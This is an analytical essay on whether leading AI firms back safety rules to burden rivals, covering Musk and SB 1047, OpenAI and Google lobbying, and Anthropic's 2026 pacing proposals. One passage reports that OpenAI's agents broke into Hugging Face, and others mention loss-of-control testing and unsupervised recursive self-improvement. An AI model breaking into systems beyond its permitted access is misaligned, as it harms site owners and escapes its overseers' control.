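If Musk backed SB 1047 because he thinks AI is dangerous, we would expect him to have said so before he had xAI to protect, and to support other rules against severe risks even when they bind xAI. He called for AI regulation in 2014 and 2017, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice. The posts about Hassabis and Amodei also fit this explanation.

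Musk's belief that AI is dangerous should also have made xAI careful, but there is little evidence that it did. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which would have taken little effort and delayed the model by days or weeks at most. Competition doesn't explain that omission, though it could reasonably explain why Musk founded an AI company while signing a pause letter. A company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone has reason to want a law that slows everyone. Musk's belief may well be sincere, but it has influenced what he says about how everyone should behave more than it has influenced xAI's conduct.

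### Was he trying to slow OpenAI down?

This explanation applies the catch-up version of the theory to Musk. It fits the pause letter very well, since the proposed pause would have stopped OpenAI and left xAI free, but it fits SB 1047 less well. The bill did not make companies wait for a government licence before releasing a model, so it offered xAI little time to catch up. xAI was also about to train Grok 3 above the bill's threshold, so the bill would have applied to it almost as soon as to any other company.

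The explanation also predicts that Musk's enthusiasm for safety rules would fade when xAI draws level and return when it falls behind. xAI signed the safety chapter in July 2025, when the newly released Grok 4 had made it one of the strongest companies on the Epoch index. By the summer of 2026 it had dropped to last of the five companies, though only narrowly, and Musk then praised both Hassabis's plan and Amodei's call for a slower pace. The praise fits the explanation, but the signature and his complaints about regulation at the G20 meeting do not. His remarks at Cursor show that he wants to be first, but not that he expects regulation to get him there.

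### The quarrel with Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, withdrew the suit, and sued again on 5 August. OpenAI then publicly opposed SB 1047, and within days Musk posted his support for it, three weeks after filing the second suit. The order of events suggests that spite might explain the timing.

If rivalry also determined Musk's position, he should keep taking the opposite side from OpenAI. Their responses to AB 2013 fit that pattern, since OpenAI prepared to comply and xAI sued, but the burden of disclosure is enough to explain the suit. In 2026, while their lawsuit was still running, Altman and Musk both praised Hassabis's plan and sympathised with Amodei's appeal. If Musk were guided mainly by dislike of Altman, he would have found fault with at least one of them. His distrust of an oversight body led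 by the big AI companies fits the feud less well because the body would include Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

### Was it cheap?

Musk may have supported the bill because he had little to lose, either because its duties were light or because he expected it to fail. If so, he and xAI would accept mild safety duties and fight laws that interfere with the company's business. This explanation fits xAI's conduct better than the others do. The company accepted the European safety chapter and rejected the one on copyright. It published a framework in time for SB 53, and it sued over laws that would expose its training data or might require changes to Grok's answers.

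The explanation that the bill would have put little burden on xAI has two problems. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the same duties, even though OpenAI and Google had already done some of the work that xAI still had to do. Perhaps Musk took the duties less seriously than they did, as he later did with xAI's own deadline. The more basic problem is that a light burden explains why he wouldn't object to the bill, but not why he would publicly support it and annoy people he does business with. Another explanation must therefore be added, and belief seems the best candidate.

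Whether Musk expected the bill to fail is almost impossible to test. When he posted his support, the Assembly was two days from passing the bill and the US Chamber of Commerce was already asking Newsom to veto it (Hetzner), so a well-informed person could have predicted either outcome. If Musk did expect a veto, his post did not commit xAI to anything.

### Was xAI really a laggard?

If xAI was a leader in August 2024, Musk's support fits the version of the argument in which leaders back safety rules to raise their rivals' costs. xAI's sales were small, but it was much stronger in capability and computing power, and it had raised $6 billion from investors that May. A company with billions of dollars can afford an audit whatever its sales, so xAI was unlike the $100 million company in the audit example.

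If xAI's money and computing power made it a leader, then OpenAI and Google were leaders too and should also have supported SB 1047, but they did not. As a leader, xAI should also have gone on to seek rules that burden smaller developers, and its public record contains no example. It has instead spent a year trying to overturn AB 2013, which applies to developers of every size and whose fixed costs should therefore burden small ones most.

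### How strong an exception it is

Musk's company trailed its rivals in revenue, yet he backed a rule that should have hurt trailing firms most. This contradicts the explanation that firms support safety rules to raise their rivals' costs. His remarks at the G20 meeting strengthen the contradiction, because he seems to accept that heavy regulation favours established companies. The exception is weak, though, because it depends on ranking firms by revenue rather than funding or computing power, and it rests on a single hedged post by Musk, whose company did nothing to help the bill pass.

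If xAI was a laggard, Musk's post supporting SB 1047 is not an exception to the catch-up version, which predicts that laggards will support rules that slow the leader. But the post is weak evidence for that version, because SB 1047 would have delayed OpenAI very little. The pause letter is a much better example of a laggard seeking a rule that would slow the leader, although the request was for a voluntary pause, with a moratorium only as the fallback. Musk had also been calling for regulation since long before he had any competitor to catch up with.

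## Leading firms that opposed rules binding their rivals

Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a single hedged post, but OpenAI and Google have a much longer record of opposing safety rules. Under the rivals'-costs version, leading companies should welcome a rule that also binds the companies behind them. OpenAI's models were at or near the top in capability throughout 2023 to 2025. Google's models were a little behind in August 2024, but it had more money than almost anyone else in the race. In those years, one or both companies resisted each of the main safety rules that European and Californian legislators considered.

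### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act set its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company selling one would have to manage its risks, keep records, arrange for human oversight and complete an assessment before putting it on the market. By 2022 some EU governments and legislators wanted to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too, since customers could use them for high-risk purposes. The change would have bound every company that offered a general-purpose system in Europe.

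Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against a proposal to label all general-purpose AI systems high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if some customers might put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had already lobbied along similar lines, asking that the strictest duties fall on companies that deploy a model in a risky setting rather than on the company that built it. A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described the same aim. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 left out the blanket high-risk label and gave developers a shorter list of duties.

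OpenAI's request to move duties from developers to deployers would be a strange way to raise its rivals' costs, because the change relieves every developer, including competitors, and shifts the costs to their customers. Those customers are often smaller companies, so the request was self-serving, but a customer such as a recruitment agency does not compete with OpenAI.

Smaller developers also opposed the rules. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha persuaded their governments to resist duties on general-purpose models. Two of the experts told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, joined Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Leaders and laggards were therefore on the same side, which contradicts both versions of the theory. The catch-up version can explain why OpenAI and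 Google disliked an assessment before sale, which would have delayed them, but not why Mistral also fought the duties.

### SB 1047

Besides the protocol, shutdown and audit duties, SB 1047 contained others that mattered particularly to large companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described them in its analysis of the June version. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and publish a uniform price list for access to their models. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

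The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply. Judging by Epoch AI's later figures, they used between a quarter and two-fifths. On either estimate, the bill would have covered no existing models, only the next ones from a few rich companies.

In mid-August the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, weakened it. According to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he dropped the proposed regulatory agency and required developers to take "reasonable care", rather than give "reasonable assurance", that their models would not cause a catastrophe. The state could seek civil penalties only if a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reports that Wiener also removed the criminal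 penalties for perjury. The bill still required companies to be able to shut down their models and to send the attorney general a statement of compliance (Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*).

OpenAI opposed this weaker bill. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but objected to California enforcing it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to manage. He wrote that policy would become weaker and more fragmented if states competed for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

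Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and a planned state board only to argue that the federal government should handle such work. Kwon did not claim that OpenAI would find the duties hard or expensive to meet.

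Kwon instead named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third would have funded AI education. None would have put a safety duty on OpenAI. He also praised President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which did require developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. But the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal that order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. Kwon suggested that states address narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

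Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", which counts as opposition under the earlier coding rule. It told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* still lists Google as an opponent after the August amendments.

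Meta mainly objected to the bill's effect on open-weight models. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models like Llama, because they might be held responsible for whatever other people did with them. Meta had some grounds for this concern. Although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the fears about shutdown duties were exaggerated, it noted that a developer would stay responsible for its model even after other people had retrained it quite heavily, and it doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions.

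### What the trade associations added

The trade associations criticized SB 1047 more harshly than OpenAI did. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups told the Assembly that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill and asked for a national approach. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "unrealistic guarantees", although the bill by then required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. It also objected to liability regardless of fault, intrusive customer checks and "kill switches". NetChoice (2024), another trade group, told Newsom that mass-casualty harms from AI were "theoretical", although OpenAI had just described the same harms as a matter for the National Security Council.

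These letters are poor evidence of any one company's position. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, points out that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Yet Anthropic (2024) had labelled its own letter "support if amended".

| Company | Its own position on SB 1047 | Belonged to TechNet |
|---|---|---|
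| OpenAI | Opposed | Yes |
| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Yes |
| Meta | Registered "concerns", fought the bill in public | Yes |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, preferred a national law | – |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then neither for nor against | Yes |
| xAI | None, though Musk was in favour | – |

A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two of their European interviewees said larger companies may have more control over an association's decisions. If so, a large company can keep its own letter polite while the association opposes the regulation.

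### SB 53 and federal preemption

SB 53 was much lighter than SB 1047. The August 2025 version would have imposed reporting and auditing duties on large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, stressed that the transparency duties applied only to the largest developers.

On 12 August OpenAI wrote to Newsom about "harmonized regulation". The company's public summary doesn't mention a specific bill, but SB 53 was then before the Assembly, whose appropriations committee was due to hear it eight days later. OpenAI (2025) objected to a patchwork of state rules that could slow American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. It wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. It also wanted the state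 to exempt smaller developers from duplicate rules.

OpenAI had already signed the European code and committed to working with the federal testing centre, so under its own proposal it would have had little or nothing new to do. A company that had done neither would have had to comply with California's law in full. Although Meta had refused the code the month before, the proposal seems unlikely to have been an attempt to leave it with a burden that OpenAI escaped, because Meta could have escaped just as easily by making its own federal agreement.

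The request to exempt small developers does not fit the theory well. OpenAI wrote that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", which is nearly identical to the premise of the rivals'-costs version. A leader that wanted to use the law against small rivals would have kept quiet about this. But OpenAI gave up little by asking, since SB 53 already exempted small developers.

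The letter counts as opposition because SB 53 would have had little binding force if voluntary agreements could replace the state's requirements. Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of models for internal use from the public disclosures, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta among others, took the position "oppose unless amended".

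In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both sent the White House proposals for its AI plan that asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the government in return, and Google wanted a light federal framework. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Such preemption frees a leading company and its rivals from the same duties, so a company that expected those duties to hurt its rivals more had no reason to ask for it.

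### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a super PAC that claimed more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had also been involved. The group modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

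*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) names Mark Zuckerberg as a third founder, but this seems to be a mistake. Meta set up two committees of its own at about the same time.

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as the first target of its spending and attacked him over that law. The act imposes duties on large developers, including OpenAI's main competitors. The group wanted one national framework instead.

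Brockman's spending suggests that OpenAI did not secretly want these laws, since a company's president does not usually spend millions opposing laws his company wants. But his views may differ from OpenAI's, and the company was not among the announced backers. The committee's early backers also included Perplexity, an AI search company far smaller and weaker than OpenAI, so here too a leading firm's executive and a much weaker company were on the same side.

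### Did the opposition disprove capture?

Opponents of SB 1047 had often called it a plot by the big AI companies to shut out small ones. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that they were proved "exactly wrong" when OpenAI, Google and Meta all came out against the bill, though he doubted that any of these critics had changed their minds. Alexander supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for it. He also oversimplified slightly by counting Anthropic as a supporter of the final bill.

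His argument is good against the narrow charge that large companies designed the bill to protect themselves. If they had, they would not have spent months trying to defeat it, and there is no sign that their opposition was a pretence. But the bill could still have hurt small companies, even if no large company had asked for it. Start-ups complained, for example, that they would lose access to free open-weight models, although few of them would have had any duties under the bill.

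Alexander's opponents could also reply that capture can mean weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues use the word this broadly, provided the outcome goes against the public interest, so it covers killing a good bill as well as writing a bad one. They say that most people who use the term about AI mean only Stigler's kind, and that some companies make the accusation when it suits them.

Their study consists of 17 interviews, one with a group, which Wei held online in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the transcripts by subject.

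Most interviewees feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak or prevent it altogether. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them played it down. One thought that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about legal barriers against competitors. The other, an economist, said that barriers to entry don't matter much "when we’re talking about billion-dollar training runs". The third, a former congressional staffer, described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company wants its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

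Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned influence through agenda-setting, such as steering policymakers towards some risks and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy.

The study drew on seventeen interviews with people chosen partly through personal referrals, so it cannot measure how often anything happens. The researchers tried to reduce bias by inviting experts with varied organisational and ideological backgrounds. The interviewees also were not fitting their explanations to who took which side over SB 1047, because Wei interviewed them before that fight had properly begun.

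Birhane and colleagues reach a compatible result from news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles, including 75 Reuters articles from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. Evasion of existing laws and efforts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most common kinds. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which Kwon also argues in the letter.

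The counts are uncertain. Two researchers read each article, and they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The choice of articles also strongly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the team collected itself but in 3% of the Reuters articles. The list also has no separate entry for supporting a strict law in order to burden competitors. The study therefore documents resistance to regulation but can't show that this other kind of capture is rare.

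Under the broad definition, blocking rules can count as "capture", but that doesn't support the claim that leading firms want binding rules. If OpenAI and Google captured policy by blocking rules that would have bound their rivals, they did the opposite of what we would expect from leaders using regulation to raise their rivals' costs.

### Costs larger than the gains

A defender of the theory can say that the leaders expected the rules to hurt them more than help them. SB 1047's design gives this some support. In the audit example, every company faced the same cost, but the bill's fines rose with the cost of the model. A first violation could have cost up to $10 million on a $100 million model and up to $100 million on a $1 billion model. The June version also let courts look past corporate structures set up to avoid liability, which would worry a rich parent company more than a start-up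 with few assets to seize. The customer checks would have fallen on companies that rent out computing power, as Google does.

But the gains were small. The $100 million threshold spared the small companies that a leader might have hoped to drive out, and the rivals it did cover could afford to comply. Lovely, expanding on his article in the newsletter Obsolete, wrote that licensing might favour established companies but that "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, told The Markup that liability was what worried the companies.

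The California Chamber of Commerce's letters support this defence, since the Chamber complained at length about liability and customer checks. OpenAI's letter does not, because Kwon never mentioned a cost to OpenAI itself, although a company has good reasons not to reveal that it fears being sued. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The defence is also weak for SB 53, because even the original maximum penalty of $10 million was a small sum for OpenAI.

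Where it works, it keeps the inequality G − C > 0 but drops the assumption that leaders have large gains and small costs, which had linked the inequality to a firm's rank.

### The state or the rule

The other defence is that OpenAI and Google objected to California setting safety rules, not to safety rules in general. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's letters. Kwon wrote that frontier models need federal regulation, and OpenAI repeated the point in its 2025 letter. Microsoft's lobbyist told Lovely that his company preferred a national law, and the business coalition asked for one too. Altman had urged Congress in 2023 to create a federal licensing agency, and OpenAI signed the European code.

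OpenAI and Google also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, which sets one law for 27 countries, so concern about a patchwork of state laws does not fully explain their opposition. The federal bills that Kwon recommended contained no safety duties for developers, and preemption would have removed the state rules whether or not Congress replaced them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the content of SB 1047 as well as to a state setting the rules.

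Wiener said he too would prefer a strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one. He told Lovely that telecoms companies had used the same argument against his net neutrality bill while making it impossible for Congress to act. A company risks little by asking for a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

Some of the objection was probably sincere, because complying with many different state laws is expensive. But the costs are largely fixed, and OpenAI itself said they weigh most on young companies. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals should therefore have preferred fifty state laws to one federal law, but OpenAI asked for the single federal law.

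## Firms that kept their stance while their rank changed

OpenAI stayed at or near the top throughout its fights over the AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53, so its record cannot show what it would have done after falling behind. Anthropic and Meta are more useful cases because their ranks changed. Anthropic had a fraction of OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in more than $5 billion a month. Meta fell from level with OpenAI in capability to well behind it. If rank decides stance, a company that moves this far should eventually change sides.

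### Anthropic's record

| Date | What Anthropic did | Its rank at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | "Support if amended" on SB 1047, then a guarded letter to Newsom | Level with OpenAI in capability, far behind in revenue |
| June 2025 | Opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, criticised the RAISE Act | Near the top in capability, behind OpenAI in revenue |
| September 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 | Fourth on the Epoch index |
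| February 2026 | Dropped its pledge to pause on its own | Second on the Artificial Analysis index |
| June 2026 | Proposed an agency able to block releases | Level with OpenAI on the Epoch index |
| 12 September 2026 | First pacing essay | Just behind OpenAI on the Epoch index |
| October 2026 | Its draft federal bill leaked | Joint first on the Epoch index |
| 30 November 2026 | Second pacing essay | First on both indices earlier that month |

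In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the proposed state agency and let companies choose their own precautions, but hold them liable if those precautions failed and a catastrophe followed. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. This fell short of an endorsement, but it was more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta offered.

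In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it too blunt. That month Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad and worried that large fines for minor breaches would endanger smaller companies. His concern, like OpenAI's similar plea for small developers two months later, does not fit well with the idea that firms support rules to raise their rivals' costs. A year later Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, along with SB 53 and an Illinois law, SB 315. The list gives Anthropic a little too much credit, although New York's legislators had by then moved the act closer to SB 53.

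The June 2026 essay also contained Anthropic's first call for a power to block models. Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of large models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to The Decoder, the accompanying framework would also require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

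### The two pacing essays

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked the leading companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the plan as outside evaluators in each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei also wanted Congress to require transparency and audits, but he addressed most of the essay to companies, so it is weaker evidence of a stance on binding rules than its reputation suggests.

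Part 2, published on 30 November, was about legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column, sets out the five principles in some detail:

1. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or sale.
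3. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

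The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with people no longer involved.

These demands go well beyond the draft bill that leaked in October, which gave a narrow power to halt a model through a federal judge. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended that draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post in his newsletter, thezvi. Cimino said the pacing ideas were too new for Anthropic to have worked out whether they could become law. He also pointed out that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz accepted this as a big improvement on earlier rules, but overall he thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, on which Anthropic had based it.

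The draft would also have preempted parts of state law. Cimino replied that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would narrow the wording. In the passages of Part 2 that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. October was therefore the only time in two years that Anthropic's text was clearly softer than its earlier statements, and the company began backing away from that text within days.

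### One stance or a growing one?

Anthropic's overall support for safety laws stayed much the same. It gave SB 1047 conditional support and then qualified approval, and it backed the later laws once it was satisfied with the text. But its view of how much the law should demand changed greatly. In 2024 it favored liability after a disaster, and in 2026 it favored a government limit on the pace of research.

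Anthropic's growth weakens the case for using it as evidence against the theory. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The version of the theory based on rivals' costs predicts that a company rising this fast will want heavier rules, and Anthropic did ask for them.

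Amodei explains the change differently. In the June essay, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so strict rules risked imposing pointless work while missing the real threats. Anthropic therefore asked for disclosure first, and for targeted legislation once the evidence supported it. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking skills alarmed governments and banks, provided that evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which strengthened the case for legislation.

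Revenue and danger grew together, so the general trend fits both accounts, but events from the third quarter of 2026 onward help slightly to distinguish them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. That was slow growth for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI in those months. Amodei first called for a slowdown during that quarter, and he asked for still more in November, after Anthropic's models had returned to the top of two indices. Anthropic's demands therefore grew both when it was slipping and when it was recovering, which fits a response to danger better than a response to rank. But this period is only a few months long, and because an essay takes time to write, its date may not show where Anthropic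 ranked when Amodei decided what to ask for.

### The dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin of Encode later included the change in a list of complaints about the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that the new version abandons the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks.

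Dropping the voluntary pledge was not a change of stance in the sense used here, because the pledge was not a binding rule. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone can sincerely want a law that slows everyone and still refuse to slow down first. The same fear could explain why Musk signed a pause letter while founding xAI.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps without waiting for its rivals. Amodei disclosed in November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). One post that Hot Air reproduces mocks this as a missed deadline presented as restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell which it was. If the company did choose to wait, the delay wasn't trivial, because the typical lead on the Epoch index has lasted about seven weeks.

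The pledge still counts against the most flattering explanation of Anthropic's record, that the company simply acts on its fear of the technology. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei still promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. But he decides when that condition is met. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit the evaluators on its own but will do the rest of the pacing only if the whole industry does. He writes elsewhere that, in practice, the evaluators have received less than full employee access because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

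### Winning while asking for a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the criticism most pointedly, five days after the first essay. He thinks Amodei believes what he says. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had had two profitable quarters and was planning a stock-market listing, which Amodei was not worried enough to delay. Karpf describes the plan as proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic will revise if they get in its way.

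The argument holds even without small companies or fixed costs. Anthropic already tests its models, publishes risk reports and lets in outside evaluators. A law requiring these practices would cost it almost nothing extra, while a rival without them would have to hire people and change its routines. In the inequality, C is close to zero for a company whose existing practices become law. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described the same tactic two years earlier.

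Karpf's point about the evaluators is well supported, although Altman promised the same arrangement for OpenAI within a day, so the law would give Anthropic little advantage over its main competitor. There is less support for Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. By November Amodei was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and was asking for a government agency that could stop his own company from training a model.

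The waiting period also doesn't fit the charge that Anthropic wants rules that would burden others more than itself. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. One item on Calvin's list was that Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay this work.

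How odd this is depends on a detail that the outline leaves open. The rule could preserve a lead or destroy it, depending on whether the agency compares a new model with its developer's previous one or with the best on the market. Suppose the leader finishes a model 60 days before its nearest rival, and both would normally use the new model to start developing its successor immediately. If the law makes both wait 90 days, the leader stays 60 days ahead. But if the rival's model doesn't count as "significantly more capable" because something as good already exists, the rival can start without waiting, 30 days before the leader.

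Amodei's critics disagree about which of these he wants. Hot Air reproduces two mocking posts from the day Part 2 appeared. According to one, the slowdown would let Anthropic stay ahead, and according to the other, it would force competitors to wait while Anthropic caught up. A column on the Korean news site OhmyNews called the timing suspicious because Google's Gemini 4 had just closed in on Claude, whereas Karpf had found it suspicious in September because Anthropic was winning. If being ahead, being behind and being chased all count as motives for the same proposal, Anthropic's rank doesn't help explain it.

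Karpf's prediction that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in the company's way is more useful, because events can prove it wrong. The dropped pledge and the limited access for evaluators support it. A better test would come if Congress took up the waiting period and Anthropic's lobbyists had to decide whether to fight for it.

### Sacks and the training threshold

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since October 2025. He replied to the first pacing essay with a post saying "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI together make up the frontier and can slow it by slowing themselves. In his view, they needed neither an antitrust exemption nor evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big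 AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post at length.

This is a fair challenge to a company that claims a widening lead, but the company could easily lose that lead if it waited 60 to 90 days before each new round of research while Google and the others did not. Amodei answered in Part 2 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

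Sacks also wrote that an approval process should not replace product liability. Erickson had made a related complaint in Townhall that the first essay did not discuss liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits because it grows with the harm a product does. Amodei largely answered this complaint in Part 2, where he wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. That position could be expensive for a company trying to limit its own liability.

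Sacks more specifically criticized the number that decides which models a law covers. He first did so on 17 October in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) includes the post's opening. FLOPs here are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10²⁵ is 10 trillion trillion. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if it covered only true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

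Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, hours after Part 2. Amodei had written that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Sacks asked whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks. Sacks wrote that today's leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the threshold in Anthropic's draft, and that even SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. OhmyNews quotes his further point that a start-up that fine-tunes (retrains for its own purposes) an open-weight model of that size would presumably inherit all the duties.

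Sacks is right that the number is old. The EU uses it in the AI Act, and the leading models had passed it by 2024. It is also a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. A company that wanted a law that covered only frontier models would have no obvious reason to choose it.

But to be covered by Anthropic's June framework, a developer had to meet the operations threshold and also have large AI revenue or a large research budget. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model therefore has no duties until its revenue or research budget outgrows that of an ordinary start-up. Sacks's charge about small firms holds only if Anthropic's lobbyists were seeking the low threshold without the revenue or budget condition.

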